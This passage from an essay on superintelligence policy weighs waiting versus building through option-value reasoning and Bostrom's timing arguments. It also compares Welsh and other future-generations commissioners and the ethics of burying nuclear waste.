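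The remaining substitute is to keep options open so that future people can decide for themselves. This requires the least knowledge of what they will want. A ban lets them build superintelligence later, whereas building it now might prevent them from ever refusing it. However, to keep that option open, each generation would have to inspect data centres and punish violators, and would go without whatever a safe superintelligence could have given it.

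### What waiting is worth

Economists can calculate whether keeping an option open is worthwhile. The method comes from *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974), which considers whether to develop a piece of wilderness before anyone knows how valuable it will be. Nobody can turn a housing estate back into ancient forest, so waiting has an extra value because people may learn something that changes their minds while they can still choose whether to build.

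In a version for superintelligence with invented numbers, building it would have a 70% chance of going well and a 30% chance of going badly. Waiting would reduce the gain from 100 to 90 because people would miss some of the benefits.

| Choice | Goes well (70%) | Goes badly (30%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | +100 | −200 | +10 |
| Wait, find out which case holds, and build only if it would go well | +90 | 0 | +63 |
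| Wait, find out nothing, and build anyway | +90 | −200 | +3 |

Building now is worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 200, or +10, so someone who compared it only with never building would build. But waiting for the evidence is worth 0.7 × 90, or +63. Waiting would still be slightly better than building now even if the delay reduced the gain from 100 to 15.

Waiting scores 7 points lower than building now if it reveals nothing, and 53 points higher if it reveals everything. With these numbers, waiting is the better choice if the chance of learning the answer is above about 12%.

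The calculation depends on people using the time well. If Ball is right that safety research requires building large parts of a superintelligence, a ban that also stopped that research would leave everyone in the bottom row.

The example supports waiting for evidence. It doesn't by itself support a vote, because a dictator or a chief executive could use the same table and reach the same answer. Waiting helps a little with consent, since today's children could be old enough to vote by the time the evidence arrived. But the case for asking them needs a separate argument, such as the one from self-government.

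### Refusal binds the future too

A generation that refuses to build superintelligence also makes a choice for its descendants, who might suffer cancer, poverty and an engineered plague that a superintelligence could have stopped. If the plague killed everyone, the refusal would be as irreversible as any decision to build.

In *Astronomical Waste*, Nick Bostrom (2003) considers how much is lost by delaying the settlement of the galaxies around our own. Even on his most cautious estimate, every second of delay loses the potential for more than ten trillion human lives. He nevertheless concludes that anyone who wants as many good lives as possible should put reducing the risk of extinction ahead of speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a short delay loses only a tiny part of the total, while extinction loses all of it. He calculates that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage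 point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

He added that people who care mainly about those already alive should put more weight on speed. Bostrom (2026) develops this argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. About 170,000 people die every day, so he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. Suppose that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that a superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone at once, building it immediately raises life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which is true for any risk below about 97%.

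This compares building superintelligence now with never building it. Bostrom also asks how long to wait if safety research keeps reducing the risk. In his simplest model, with the risk falling by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months if the risk starts at 20% and about nine years if it starts at 50%. In both cases, the launch would still have nearly a one in five chance of killing everyone.

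Most people would find that gamble appalling, and Bostrom's own adjustments for caution make some delays longer. But for anyone thinking about future generations, a larger problem is that the model leaves them out. An introductory note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* says that he had planned to analyse the question from their side too, but set that aside to keep the paper from growing. A reply in the discussion of the paper, apparently by Bostrom, says that he wouldn't endorse its focus on existing people all things considered. So he doesn't seem to have changed his mind since 2003, because the paper answers a different question.

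Together, the two papers suggest that the old and the sick, who can vote, have the most to gain from speed, while people born centuries from now would gain far more from safety. A trustee for those future people should therefore argue for patience, but not for a permanent ban, which would deny them the benefits.

Bostrom fears that a pause could turn into a permanent ban without anyone choosing it. He compares people who keep putting off the launch to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but thinks "not today" every time. This could happen even if everyone acted rationally. If the people in charge are always healthy and middle-aged, waiting another 20 years may suit them, and in 20 years their successors may feel the same. He thinks competition would normally prevent this, but an international body that could stop everyone would remove the competition. He also thinks a moratorium is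 more likely to become permanent if it comes from a political movement that stigmatises superintelligence, which is roughly the kind of movement Tegmark hoped to create.

Bostrom and the Statement on Superintelligence also differ on when to pause. Bostrom would move quickly until a system is almost ready and then stop for months or a few years, because researchers could learn most by testing the system itself. The Statement would stop development much earlier. Bostrom's plan might produce better evidence, but it relies on the system staying contained during the tests and on its owners being willing to wait once they have it.

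### Officials who speak for people not yet born

A few countries have appointed somebody to represent future generations. Wales created a Future Generations Commissioner under a 2015 act. According to *The Well-being of Future Generations Act* (Minnis, 2026), a briefing for the Welsh Parliament, the Commissioner serves for seven years as a "guardian" of future people's interests. The Commissioner can advise 55 public bodies, including the Welsh ministers, review how they take account of the long term, and make recommendations. The bodies must take all reasonable steps to follow these recommendations, but the act lets them refuse if they have a good reason.

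The best-known test came in 2019, when the Welsh government cancelled a motorway around Newport that would have cost more than £1 billion. Sophie Howe, then the Future Generations Commissioner, had campaigned against it. But the first minister cited the cost and environmental damage as his reasons, so it is hard to tell how much Howe influenced the decision.

The Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee's *Fit for the Future?* (2026) looks back at the act's first ten years. The committee found that most witnesses thought the Commissioner good value for money, but that the act had mixed results and few members of the public had heard of it. Sceptics complained of its "lack of teeth". Formal reviews held public bodies to account effectively, but accounting rules prevented the Commissioner from saving money to pay for them. The committee wanted the next government to consider letting the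 Commissioner start legal challenges, and having the parliament, instead of ministers, appoint the Commissioner and fund the post.

Mick Antoniw, a former minister who sat on the committee, was harsher. He warned that the act could become a "bureaucratic tick-box exercise", the Caerphilly Observer reported. In IWA's *A Senedd that works for Future Generations* (2026), the current Commissioner, Derek Walker, proposed a parliamentary Committee for the Future. Finland's parliament has had one since 1993.

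Stronger offices have not lasted, and future people had no votes to defend them. Israel's parliament appointed a commissioner in 2001 who could in practice delay a bill by asking for time to study it. When his term ended in 2006, nobody replaced him. Hungary's commissioner, who took office in 2008, could go to court over environmental damage, but from 2012 the government reduced the post to that of a deputy ombudsman.

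None of these officials can consent on behalf of future generations, because none has the power to refuse. Giving one official a veto over superintelligence would go too far, since voters would have no say over someone who claimed to speak for billions of people who couldn't contradict her. A power to delay a licence for a year or two would be more reasonable, because it would allow time for evidence to emerge and leave the decision to elected politicians.

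### Leaving waste to descendants

With nuclear waste, governments have already had to justify imposing a burden on future generations they can't consult. The plutonium in the waste stays dangerous for more than 250,000 years, far longer than any government has lasted.

Most governments plan to bury their nuclear waste permanently. Shrader-Frechette (1993), in *Burying Uncertainty*, gives their moral argument that the generation that made the waste should deal with it and not leave the job to its descendants. A sealed store shouldn't need guards or inspectors, so it should still work if people forget it is there.

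Shrader-Frechette doubts that anyone can promise this. At Maxey Flats in Kentucky, the operators of a site for less dangerous waste said that plutonium would take 24,000 years to move half an inch, but it travelled two miles in under ten years. She would keep the most dangerous waste in stores that people can monitor and reopen, at least for the next century, while scientists look for something better. She concedes that waste that is easy to monitor can't also be completely cut off from the outside world.

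Kermisch describes the conflict as one between protecting future generations and respecting their choices. Which matters more may depend on whether those generations remember where the waste is. People a century from now could reopen a store and use a better method. People 10,000 years from now may not know the store exists, so being able to reopen it would not help them and might be dangerous. She therefore thinks that keeping waste retrievable has fewer benefits than its supporters usually assume.

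International standards promise fair treatment across generations, but Shrader-Frechette argues in *Ethical Theory Versus Unethical Practice* that the agencies behind them support practices that discriminate against future people. A company or government could likewise break a promise it makes on behalf of people in 2200.

A superintelligence would present a similar choice. Its makers could design it to protect people forever and make it impossible to alter, but then nobody could correct a mistake in the design. Or they could let each generation change the superintelligence's instructions, which would respect people's choices but also let a careless or tyrannical generation ruin things for later ones.

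Any decision governments make about nuclear waste will leave their descendants some kind of burden because the waste already exists, but nobody has to build a superintelligence before finding out whether later generations could change it.
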